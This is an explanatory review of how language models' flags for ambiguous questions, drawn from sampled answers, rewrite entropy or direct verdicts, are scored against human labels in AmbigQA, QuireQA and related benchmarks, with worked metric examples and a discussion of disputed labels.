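# How well language models' ambiguity flags match human judgments of ambiguous questions

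## What it means to flag a question as ambiguous and to check the flag against people

Ambiguity detection is the task of telling whether a question has more than one possible meaning. To do this with a language model, researchers either sample several outputs and measure how much they differ, or ask the model directly whether the question is ambiguous. They use the result to decide whether to flag the question as ambiguous. They then compare the flags with human labels, which show which questions in a benchmark (a shared test set) people judged ambiguous.

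A chat system can use an ambiguity flag to decide whether to ask the user what they meant or answer straight away. Developers can also use flags in place of human labels in training data, to avoid paying annotators. If the flags don't match human judgment, the system asks users needless questions or answers questions they didn't ask, and the training data contains incorrect labels.

### One question, two readings

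*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A reading is one specific meaning that the question can have. A rewrite is a more specific version of the question that states one reading, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 Jungle Book film?"

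Philosophers and linguists distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011), an expression is ambiguous when it has several legitimate interpretations, and underspecified when its meaning is clear but leaves a detail open. If someone with three sisters plans to visit "one of my sisters", the phrase has only one meaning but doesn't specify which sister. The snake question becomes underspecified rather than ambiguous if it is reworded as "Name anyone who has voiced the snake in a Jungle Book film", which has one meaning and two right answers. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) treats underspecification as the wider category. It includes every ambiguous sentence, because further information would settle the sentence's reading, as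 well as sentences like "Don't spend too much", which are underspecified without being ambiguous.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyday speech blurs this distinction. Research on question answering mostly does too. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) calls "Who was the president?" ambiguous because the year is missing. In the benchmarks, a missing year, place or name is usually enough for a question to count as ambiguous.

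### Three ways to get a flag

**Answer disagreement** is how much a model's answers to the same question vary across repeated runs. They can vary because the model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers per question, plus one "greedy" answer, for which the model takes the most likely next piece of text at every step. They then computed the share of sampled answers that differ from the greedy one, and the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. If seven of the ten sampled answers to the snake question are "Sterling Holloway", three are "Scarlett Johansson", and the greedy answer is "Sterling Holloway", the two scores are 0.3 and 0.2.

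Cole and colleagues treated two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so "Holloway" and "Sterling Holloway" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, one of the baselines in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by grouping answers that imply each other before measuring their spread.

**Reading disagreement** leaves the answers out. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prompt a model to write rewrites of the question, or to reply that it needs none. A second prompt groups rewrites that express the same reading. If a share p₁ of the rewrites falls in the first group, p₂ in the second and so on, the spread is the entropy of these shares:

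H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when every rewrite expresses the same reading, 1 bit when two readings are equally common, and 2 bits when four readings are equally common.

In an invented example, six of ten sampled rewrites of a question concern the 1967 film and four concern the 2016 film. The entropy of this split is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits. A second question's rewrites split 9 to 1, which gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. These entropies are scores, and a score becomes a flag only when someone sets a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 bits flags only the first question, while a threshold of 0.4 bits flags both.

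These numbers depend heavily on how the rewrites are grouped. If a program treats ten differently worded rewrites as separate readings, the entropy is 3.32 bits even when all ten mean the same thing. The shares also measure how often the model wrote a reading, which may differ from how likely a user is to mean it. Nahum and colleagues therefore test a variant that replaces the shares in the formula with the model's estimates of how plausible each reading is.

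**The direct verdict** is the model's reply when asked whether a question is ambiguous. The prompt usually includes a definition. The prompt in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) defines a sentence as ambiguous if it has more than one distinct and plausible interpretation without extra context, and restricts the answer to Yes or No. It also includes worked examples, with "The chicken is ready to eat" labeled Yes and "The chicken is ready to be eaten" labeled No.

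A verdict can also be a score. Chen and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Nahum and colleagues ask for a rating between 0 and 1 and average three replies.

### Why sampled answers differ, and why they sometimes do not

Answer disagreement has an obvious weakness as a sign of ambiguity: a model that does not know the answer will also give varying answers. Cole and colleagues set out the problem by splitting question answering into two steps, finding the meaning of the question and then finding the answer under that meaning. For a question q, readings d and an answer a,

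P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q),

where the sum runs over the readings. Doubt about which reading applies is what they call denotational uncertainty. Doubt about the answer to a question whose reading is settled is epistemic uncertainty, and it comes from gaps in what the model knows.

Suppose two models answer the snake question. One knows both films and takes each reading half the time, so half its answers are Holloway and half Johansson. The other always assumes the question is about the 1967 film but is unsure of the cast, so it answers Holloway half the time and one other actor the rest. Both models' answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten would measure the split more precisely but would not show its cause. Chen and colleagues raise this objection against all methods that use only sampled answers.

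The opposite failure is to leave an ambiguous question unflagged. If a model gives one reading a probability of 1, the sum above reduces to a single term, and a model that knows the answer under that reading repeats it every time. Ten samples might all be "Scarlett Johansson", even though the question is still ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks when "the team" won "the championship" and gets a fluent, confident answer about a team and a championship that the model chose. Missing knowledge can have the same effect, since, as Tang and colleagues point out, a model that knows only the 2016 film has only one answer to give. Researchers dispute whether ambiguity is a property of the question alone or also depends on the model, and the answer determines whether such a model is wrong not to flag the question.

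Some older evidence suggests that models settle on default readings. Wildenburg and colleagues tested open models up to the generation of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and found that the models showed little uncertainty when interpreting underspecified sentences, where linguistic theory predicts a good deal of it.

Nahum and colleagues prove that missing knowledge can hide or inflate disagreement among a model's answers. If we sample readings instead of answers, the model needs to know only that there are two films, not who voiced the snake. But if every rewrite concerns the 2016 film, the entropy over readings is also 0. Nahum and colleagues' prompt tries to prevent this by requiring at least two distinct rewrites unless the question is already clear, but this may produce readings that no user would have in mind.

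Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous does not rely on variation between samples, so it can in principle catch an ambiguous question on which every sampled answer agrees. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that models often labeled a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, but almost always answered the same question without seeking clarification when it was posed normally. The weakness of a direct verdict is that it depends on the model's notion of ambiguity and on how readily the model answers yes.

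### Scoring flags against human labels

Once every question has a human label and either a flag or none, there are four possible outcomes.

| | People label it ambiguous | People label it clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | hit | false alarm |
| Model does not flag it | miss | correct pass |

All four assume that the human label is correct. But in AmbigQA, the collection of search-engine questions that most of the studies use, some labels are disputed, and a flag counted as a false alarm may mark an ambiguity that the annotators missed.

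Suppose a test set has 100 questions, 53 of them labeled "ambiguous", and a detector flags 50 questions, with 35 hits and 15 false alarms. That leaves 18 misses and 32 correct passes.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 35 of 50, or 0.70. Recall is the share of ambiguous questions that get a flag, here 35 of 53, or 0.66. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses, so correct passes don't affect it. Here F1 is 70/103, or 0.68.

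Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters, here the detector and the benchmark, agree beyond chance. They agree on 67 of the 100 questions. If the detector had assigned its 50 flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 50. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.34. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

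AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from scores and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting half. Suppose three ambiguous questions have entropies of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, and two clear ones have entropies of 0.47 and 0 bits. The ambiguous question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and ties in the other, so AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a detector that only outputs yes or no, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of clear questions it doesn't flag, which is 0.67 for the invented detector.

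These measures can conflict badly, as they do for a program that flags every question without looking at the wording. On the same 100 questions, it gets 53 hits, 47 false alarms and no misses, so its precision is 0.53, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 106/153, or 0.69. That F1 is slightly higher than the real detector's, but the program's AUROC and kappa are both at chance level. AUROC is 0.5 because every question has the same score, which makes every pair a tie, and kappa is 0 because chance alone accounts for all the agreement.

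The 53 percent figure is the actual share of ambiguous questions in the AmbigQA test by Cole and colleagues. This share, the base rate, strongly affects several of the measures. The last column below shows the invented detector with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among clear questions, but on a set where only 10 percent of questions are ambiguous.

| Measure | Invented detector, 53% ambiguous | Flag everything, 53% ambiguous | Invented detector, 10% ambiguous |
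|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0 | 0.16 |

Flagging every question maximizes expected F1 when a detector has no information, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose a fraction b of n questions is ambiguous, and the detector flags c of the n questions at random. On average, bc of its flags will be correct. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of ambiguous questions, so the expected F1 is 2bc/(c + bn). For any b above zero, this rises with c and reaches 2b/(1 + b) when every question is flagged.

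So an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what flagging every question would score on the same test set. For three test sets drawn from AmbigQA, that score is 0.69 for Cole and colleagues' set, 0.73 for Su and Cardie's, where 575 of 1,000 questions are labeled "ambiguous", and 0.67 for Nahum and colleagues', which is evenly balanced.

AUROC is the safer figure for comparing studies, but a system that has to decide when to ask the user for clarification needs a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Nahum and colleagues tested such a policy on AmbigQA with a simulated user. They used 30 percent of the questions to find a threshold that kept precision at 0.70 or higher, then applied it unchanged to the rest. When the system never asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer the simulated user wanted 65.9 percent of the time. With entropy over readings as the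 flag, the system asked in 13.3 percent of cases and accuracy rose to 68.3 percent. Asking every time raised accuracy to 74.0 percent, because the simulated user always supplied the right rewrite and there was no penalty for asking. Half of those requests concerned questions that people had labelled clear, which the accuracy figure does not reflect.

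## How people labelled the AmbigQA questions and which labels are disputed

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) wanted to collect every plausible answer to a question. The ambiguity labels that later studies rely on are a by-product of that work. The 14,042 questions come from Natural Questions, Google's dataset of queries typed into its search engine. Earlier research had mostly assumed that each of these questions has one right answer. AmbigQA is the task and AmbigNQ is the dataset, but many papers call both AmbigQA.

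### How the labels came about

Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked for all plausible answers to a question using a search box limited to English Wikipedia. They entered a single answer if they found only one, and otherwise paired each answer with a rewrite that changed the question as little as possible. They did not give a separate yes-or-no judgment of ambiguity. Researchers treat a published annotation with several question-answer pairs as the human label "ambiguous".

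Some questions depend on the date, such as "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" For these, annotators wrote versions of the question about up to three of the most recent events before January 1, 2018. This rule later led to disputed labels.

Two people separately annotated each of the 2,002 development and 2,004 test questions. A third person then approved or rejected their annotations, or combined the valid parts into a new one. Min and colleagues skipped this validation when the two annotators' answers matched exactly, which happened in 37 percent of cases. The 10,036 training questions had one annotator each and no validation.

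Annotators found several answers for more than half of the development and test questions, compared with 47 percent of the training questions. Min and colleagues suspect that one annotator working alone finds fewer answers, which would mean the label depends partly on how many people searched.

The AmbigQA paper also sorts the ambiguities in a sample of 100 development items into six kinds. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an item can belong to more than one kind.

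| Kind | Share | Example | What the rewrites separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event references | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | An informal and a legal wedding |
| Properties | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *The Seven Deadly Sins*? | Counts with and without a bonus episode |
| Entity references | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | A father and son who both played football |
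| Answer types | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | The group and its lead singer |
| Time dependency | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | Different seasons |
| Multiple sub-questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | The two offices |

### What the agreement figures measure

Min and colleagues report three figures, all about the answers that people wrote. The two annotators' answer lists for the development questions had an average F1 of 60.8 out of 100, where F1 is twice the number of shared answers divided by the combined length of the two lists.

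If one annotator lists two dates and the other lists only one of them, their F1 is 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 67 out of 100, even though only the first treated the question as ambiguous. Their F1 is 0 if each lists two dates with none in common, even though both treated it as ambiguous.

Validators accepted all the annotations for a question 76 percent of the time and made changes the other 24 percent. They could see the annotators' work, so the 76 percent doesn't measure agreement between independent judgments. Min and colleagues also compared their own answers with the validators' on 50 questions and got an F1 of 89.0. They conclude that people mostly agree on which answers are valid. But none of these figures measures how often two people agree that a question is ambiguous, so they don't provide a human benchmark for a detector's kappa.

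The labels also depend on how the annotations are combined, because a question can have more than one accepted annotation, and one may give a single answer while another gives several. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) counts a question as ambiguous if at least one annotator found several answers, which makes 7,207 of the 14,042 questions (51 percent) ambiguous. Requiring every annotation to contain several answers could only lower that number.

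### Readings that the asker may not have considered

The *AmbigQA* dataset card shows the full record for "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" Natural Questions gives one answer, December 17, 1989. The annotator searched Wikipedia for the question as worded and got ten results. Four gave the same date for the start of the show, and one mentioned that the family had appeared in short cartoons on *The Tracey Ullman Show* in 1987. The record therefore has two rewrites of the question, one about the shorts, which started on April 19, 1987, and one about the half-hour show.

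The person who typed the query may never have heard of the shorts. According to the dataset card, many of the ambiguities become apparent only after someone examines a large collection of text. Stelmakh and colleagues note that users often ask ambiguous questions because they don't know enough about the subject to see why there might be several answers.

The label "ambiguous" means that annotators found several answers when they researched the question. It doesn't show that the asker hesitated between them, or that different askers meant different things. A model that always answers "December 17, 1989" may give most people the date they wanted, but it is still counted as missing an ambiguous question if it doesn't flag it.

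### Earlier doubts about the labels

Stelmakh and colleagues trained 27 annotators to write paragraph-long answers covering all the readings of a question. They started with 6,790 of the ambiguous questions, having removed those with more than six rewrites. They then dropped 474 of these, or 7 percent, because annotators raised concerns about the validity of the rewrites. They caution that some of the concerns may reflect the annotators' own misunderstandings. But the annotators may also have let some doubtful cases pass, because their job was to connect the rewrites they received, not to decide whether the question needed them.

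*CondAmbigQA* (2025) used GPT-4o to screen questions from a dataset based on ASQA, because the answers to many supposedly ambiguous questions didn't differ meaningfully. It kept 200 questions. This screening doesn't help much for comparing models with people, because a language model decided which questions to keep.

Tang and colleagues checked questions by hand to build AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 ambiguous questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. They kept a question only if its original wording supports more than one answer. "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" qualifies because the botanical and culinary answers differ. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" does not qualify, because its rewrites only separate the "when" from the "where".

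They also rejected "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which has AmbigQA rewrites for 2017, 2016 and June 2014. They thought "latest" has one answer and that adding a date changes the question. They rejected "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" for a similar reason, since one of its rewrites asks about the first woman to land one.

Tang and colleagues define ambiguity more narrowly than Min and colleagues, so these labels aren't necessarily annotators' mistakes. Min and colleagues count multiple sub-questions as a kind of ambiguity, and the iPhone rewrites follow the pattern of their rule for questions that depend on the date. Tang and colleagues also found factual errors, such as a wrong filming date for the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre*, but an error like that affects the answer and not necessarily the ambiguity label.

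### Ambiguity as conflict between answers

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, challenge the definition more broadly. They call a question ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" meets this condition because the answer is Tbilisi if Georgia means the country and Atlanta if it means the US state.

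AmbigQA also labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous, because its answers name a peak, a state and a country. All three describe the same location at different scales, so all can be correct at once. Lee and colleagues label the question unambiguous.

To apply the definition, they ask whether one reply could include both answers without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. If so, the answers belong to the same reading. This test merges items on a list, such as the filming locations of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, and answers at different levels of detail, such as the tree's peak and state. It also merges different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist for "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?" Min and colleagues had treated this last pattern as a kind of ambiguity, under "answer types".

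Lee and colleagues also exclude questions from the ambiguous class if the different readings all lead to the same answers, since a system can answer these without asking what the user meant. This makes sense for deciding when to ask for clarification, but a detector that measures disagreement between readings could correctly find two readings in such a question and get no credit for it. Lee and colleagues define ambiguity only by valid answers, not by a particular model's knowledge, so that labels don't change with the model.

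### Testing the definition on the Simpsons question

Lee and colleagues continue to label the question of when the Simpsons first aired as ambiguous. If "the Simpsons" can mean either the shorts or the half-hour show, the two dates conflict, because a single program can't have first aired on both.

But if "the Simpsons" covers everything the characters appear in, 1987 is the only right answer, and the rewrite about the half-hour show narrows the question, much as "first woman" narrows the quad jump question. By Tang and colleagues' reasoning, the question would then be clear. The conflict test can't settle this, because someone has to decide what "the Simpsons" can mean before they know which answers are valid.

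The test also has to compare bare answers, without explanations. A reply can truthfully state that the shorts began in 1987 and the show in 1989, or that Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta the capital of the state. If such explanations were allowed, even the Georgia question would pass as clear.

Even then, the definition can give a debatable result. "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?" has two answers because this happened twice, and Tang and colleagues consider it ambiguous. But a reply that lists both dates contains nothing false, and the rule for merging lists seems to make the question unambiguous. The definition works well for the bristlecone pine question, where the answers differ only in detail, but it leaves more to the annotator's judgment when an event happened twice or a name has a broad and a narrow sense.

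### Relabeling the questions for QuireQA

Lee and colleagues built QuireQA, a benchmark of 4,703 queries, by applying their definition to questions from four sources: AmbigNQ, web searches, questions about people and things that share a name, and instructions written by people. They sorted the queries into four classes.

| Class | Example | All of QuireQA | From AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, visible from the wording | who sings this | 1,512 | 0 |
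| Ambiguous, requires knowledge to notice | What does Billy Preston play? | 737 | 414 |
| Unambiguous, closed | Who directed The Godfather? | 1,458 | 1,254 |
| Unambiguous, open | How can I sleep well at night? | 996 | 11 |

For the AmbigNQ part, they sampled 2,000 questions and removed 321 whose answers change over time. They changed 206 of the remaining 1,679 from ambiguous to unambiguous. They changed 15 in the other direction because the original annotators had missed a competing reading. The final counts imply that 605 of the 1,679 questions were labeled ambiguous before the revision, so about a third of those 605 lost the label.

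The authors did all the labeling themselves. To measure reliability, two of them independently labeled 150 queries from the four classes and agreed on 88 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. They settled their disagreements by discussion or asked a third author to decide.

This is high agreement, but 50 of the 150 queries were ambiguous from their wording alone, including keyboard noise such as "iuuui". If the two authors agreed on all 50, they agreed on 82 of the other 100, where the AmbigQA disputes lie. They were also applying a definition from their own paper, so their agreement shows that two people who know the definition well can apply it consistently, but not that ordinary users would judge the same queries ambiguous.

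### How new labels change a detector's score

A detector that matched the original labels on all 1,679 questions would flag 605 of them. After the relabeling, the same output would contain 206 false alarms and 15 misses.

| | Original labels | Lee and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 605 | 399 |
| False alarms | 0 | 206 |
| Misses | 0 | 15 |
| Correct passes | 1,074 | 1,059 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.66 |
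| Recall | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Conversely, a detector that flags exactly the 414 questions that are ambiguous under the new labels has a perfect F1 on those labels and 0.78 on the original ones. Each detector outscores the other on the labels it matches, so a ranking of detectors can depend on which definition of ambiguity the benchmark uses. Relabelling also lowers the share of questions labelled ambiguous from 36 to 25 percent. It could have similar effects on CLAMBER, a later benchmark that reuses AmbigQA questions.

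### A detector that looks for conflict

Lee and colleagues also built a detector called ARCHIVE. A small classifier first flags queries that are visibly incomplete or malformed. For the rest, a language model writes candidate answers as short statements, and ARCHIVE keeps the ten most frequent, repeating some if there are fewer than ten. A second model judges whether one statement in each pair implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A trained classifier then uses the resulting grid of judgments and a numerical representation of the question to predict one of the three remaining classes.

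The language model may generate a false answer that contradicts the right ones. Lee and colleagues therefore insert a false answer during training and penalize the classifier if its prediction changes. One false answer typically produces contradictions in a single row and column of the grid, while two real readings produce them throughout the grid.

On QuireQA's factoid questions, with Qwen2.5-14B answering without supporting documents, ARCHIVE had an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions and 85.7 for unambiguous ones. A detector based on the entropy of sampled answers scored 49.7 and 2.4, almost the same as flagging every question as ambiguous, which would score 49.7 and 0.

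But this is a weak test of answer disagreement. The entropy detector's prompt asks for all plausible responses to the question, which encourages varied output even when the question is clear. Cole and colleagues instead sampled individual answers. ARCHIVE also had an advantage because it was trained on QuireQA's own labels.

On a separate set of trivia questions, half of which GPT-4o had made vague, ARCHIVE scored 79.2 on ambiguous questions and 69.0 on unambiguous ones. The best scores by any other method were 71.1 and 68.2, so ARCHIVE had a clear lead only on the ambiguous questions.

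Much of ARCHIVE's performance doesn't depend on finding conflicts. On the full QuireQA test set, with supporting documents where available, its F1 for ambiguous queries was 89.1. This fell only to 87.6 when Lee and colleagues removed the grid and left the classifier with just the representation of the question. The score is also high partly because the set contains many malformed queries, a class on which ARCHIVE's F1 was 99.8. On questions that take knowledge to recognize as ambiguous, its F1 was 65.9. Lee and colleagues point out that the model comparing answers may not know enough about the people or places involved to recognize a contradiction.

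## Disagreement among sampled answers tested on AmbigQA

In 2023, Cole and colleagues tested whether a model's sampled outputs could predict AmbigQA's human labels. They knew of no earlier attempt to classify questions as ambiguous on any dataset. They used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that is now several generations old.

### Six detectors built on PaLM

The prompt contained six worked examples from the training data. Three were clear questions followed by their answers, and three were ambiguous questions followed by a rewrite and then an answer. PaLM could then answer the new question directly or rewrite it first. Cole and colleagues drew ten outputs at a temperature of 0.5 and one greedy output, and built six detectors. A temperature of 0.5 makes samples less varied than the model's unadjusted probabilities would.

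| Detector | Evidence that the question is ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Greedy rewrite | The greedy output begins with a rewrite |
| Rewrite vote | Many of the ten samples begin with a rewrite |
| Disagreements | Many samples give a different answer from the greedy output |
| Distinct answers | The ten samples contain many different answers |
| Greedy verdict | Given a separate prompt, the model outputs "Ambiguous" rather than "Unambiguous" |
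| Verdict vote | Many of ten samples from that separate prompt are "Ambiguous" |

The rewrite detectors are based on the assumption that PaLM rewrites questions that resemble the ambiguous examples in the prompt. The detectors that count answers don't use the rewrites, so their results don't show whether answers differ because PaLM interpreted the question differently or because it guessed.

None of the six detectors worked well. The best was right 58 percent of the time, while flagging every question would have scored 53 percent, the share of questions labeled ambiguous. Cole and colleagues also plotted precision against recall at every threshold and report that no detector's precision rose above 53 percent.

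These two results can't both be exact. If a detector flags a share c of the questions with precision p, its accuracy is 0.47 + c(2p − 1). When p is 0.53, accuracy reaches at most 0.53, which happens when the detector flags every question. An accuracy of 0.58 requires a precision of at least about 0.56. The claim about precision probably means that no detector's precision was usefully higher than the base rate.

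### Why the same samples predicted wrong answers

Cole and colleagues were mainly interested in a different task, deciding when a model should decline to answer. They measured confidence by the share of samples that match the greedy answer, which is the reverse of the "disagreements" score, and this measure worked for that task.

On a mix of ambiguous and clear AmbigQA questions, agreement among PaLM's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.731 for the probability PaLM assigned to its own output. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not ambiguous questions from clear ones. At 80 percent accuracy, PaLM could answer 26.2 percent of the questions using agreement among samples and 17.4 percent using output probability.

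The comparison is slightly biased toward sampling. Cole and colleagues point out that some outputs include a rewrite, and the extra text makes output probability harder to use as a measure of confidence. On clear questions alone, output probability scored slightly higher than agreement, 0.843 to 0.830.

Agreement can predict right answers without predicting ambiguity if it mostly depends on what the model knows. Suppose PaLM's samples agree whenever it knows an answer and vary whenever it doesn't, and that it knows about 45 percent of the answers whether or not the question is ambiguous. An invented set of 100 questions would then look like this:

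| | Labeled ambiguous | Labeled clear |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM knows an answer, samples agree | 24 | 21 |
| PaLM doesn't know, samples vary | 29 | 26 |

Disagreement among sampled answers flags all 55 questions that PaLM gets wrong. Of those 55 questions, 29 are ambiguous, so its precision as an ambiguity flag is 53 percent. This equals the base rate, the share of all the questions that are ambiguous.

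Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the answer to any reading of the question, so PaLM could answer correctly without detecting a second reading.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically when variation in a model's answers indicates ignorance. If a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees that the model doesn't give that answer a high probability, because no answer can have a high probability when the answers are widely spread. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model is right, but a model that performs well on average can't often give a wrong answer a high probability.

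When several answers can be right, the guarantee disappears. Tomov and colleagues measure a model's ignorance by how far its answer distribution p is from the true distribution p*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(a) log₂ (p*(a)/p(a))

Suppose a model answers the snake question with Holloway half the time and Johansson half the time. The divergence is 0 if the true distribution is also half and half, but log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, if Holloway is the only right answer. The model's answers are identical in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any answer distribution. Ambiguous questions could still produce more varied answers on average, but the strength of that statistical link has to be measured.

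Tomov and colleagues also found that common uncertainty measures were close to random at estimating a model's ignorance on questions with several right answers. This seems to conflict with the 0.821, but their task was harder. One of their questions asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, with an estimated true distribution of 67 percent Elsa and 33 percent Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time by Cole and colleagues' rule, but its distribution is far from the true one.

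### Whether every query is somewhat ambiguous

Cole and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be hard to predict because almost every query is somewhat ambiguous. People who type a query into a search engine believe they have given enough information. "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for the host country, but a fan who lives there may want to know the cities. The answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the date, even though the question looks clear. Cole and colleagues conclude that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the query, and that a model should always establish which question it is answering.

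AmbigQA's ambiguous and clear questions may not really differ, but a weak detector would also produce the 58 percent result. Checking whether anything else can predict the labels could help separate these explanations, because no detector should do much better than chance if the questions don't really differ.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) make such a comparison in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and computed several scores from those answers. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the human label from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer.

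| Signal from Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC on AmbigQA labels |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of sampled answers | 0.54 |
| Number of distinct meanings among sampled answers | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.71 |
| Hidden state, middle layer | 0.73 |

The human ambiguity labels are far from arbitrary, and disagreement among sampled answers doesn't capture most of what can be predicted about them. This is evidence that the questions labeled ambiguous do differ from the rest.

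The hidden-state classifiers were trained on AmbigQA's labels, unlike the entropy score, so they may have learned which topics and phrasings annotators tended to mark as ambiguous. Their results on AmbigQA therefore don't show that Llama recognizes several readings of a question. On TriviaQA, whose trivia questions Staliūnaitė and colleagues labeled with another language model, the hidden states scored only 0.54 and 0.56, no better than semantic entropy. The classifiers may have learned something specific to AmbigQA, or the machine-made labels may have been noisy.

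If ambiguity depends on the interpreter, a model's flags should also match labels made for that model better than general ones. Tang and colleagues made model-specific labels, but most of the existing detectors they tried were still close to chance. Those detectors mainly compare rewrites or simulated intentions, so this result is only indirect evidence about answer disagreement.

The most useful evidence would be how often annotators with different backgrounds disagree about which questions are ambiguous. Frequent disagreement would support Cole and colleagues' explanation and limit how well any detector could score. AmbigQA reports no figure for this. The evidence so far suggests that answer disagreement is a weak detector, though differences in how people interpret questions may explain why even detection from hidden states reaches only 0.73.

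### Giving the model the supporting passages

In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect of missing knowledge by giving the model passages that contain the answers. They used 638 questions from ASQA, the dataset built on AmbigQA. For "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?", the passages describe both a 1966 Simon & Garfunkel album and Dami Im's song for the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest.

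Shi and colleagues prompted the model ten times per question, each time asking for every plausible answer. They pooled the answers, merged matching ones and calculated the entropy. Unlike ordinary answer disagreement, this entropy can be above zero even when all the samples agree. If all ten outputs list both Dami Im and Simon & Garfunkel, the entropy is 1 bit because the pool contains two equally common answers.

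The simplest detector flags a question as ambiguous when the entropy of the sampled answers passes a threshold. Its main weakness is that wrong answers can also raise the entropy. For example, when asked who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in the film *The Sound of Music*, the model sometimes named Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song. These errors raised the entropy even though the question was clear.

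To deal with this, Shi and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. It uses whether the entropy stays high after rare answers are removed, since an answer that appears once in ten outputs is more likely to be a mistake. They had only six labeled examples, so they repeatedly held one out, put a shuffled selection of the others in the prompt, and recorded the model's answers to the held-out question, which produced 720 training cases. With only 72 training cases, accuracy was 53.0 percent.

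The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The first row is estimated from the precision of random guessing, which implies that about 58 percent of the questions were labeled ambiguous.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flag every question | about 58% |
| Number of distinct answers | 50.9% |
| Frequency of the most common answer | 51.6% |
| Direct verdict, best of three prompts | 56.9% |
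| Entropy threshold | 61.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6% |
| Random forest, retrieved passages | 58.6% |

The entropy threshold beats flagging every question by about 4 points, which is no better than the 5-point gain Cole and colleagues' best detector achieved without any passages. The random forest raises the gain to about 7 points. Its F1 is 0.74, only slightly above the score of about 0.73 from flagging every question.

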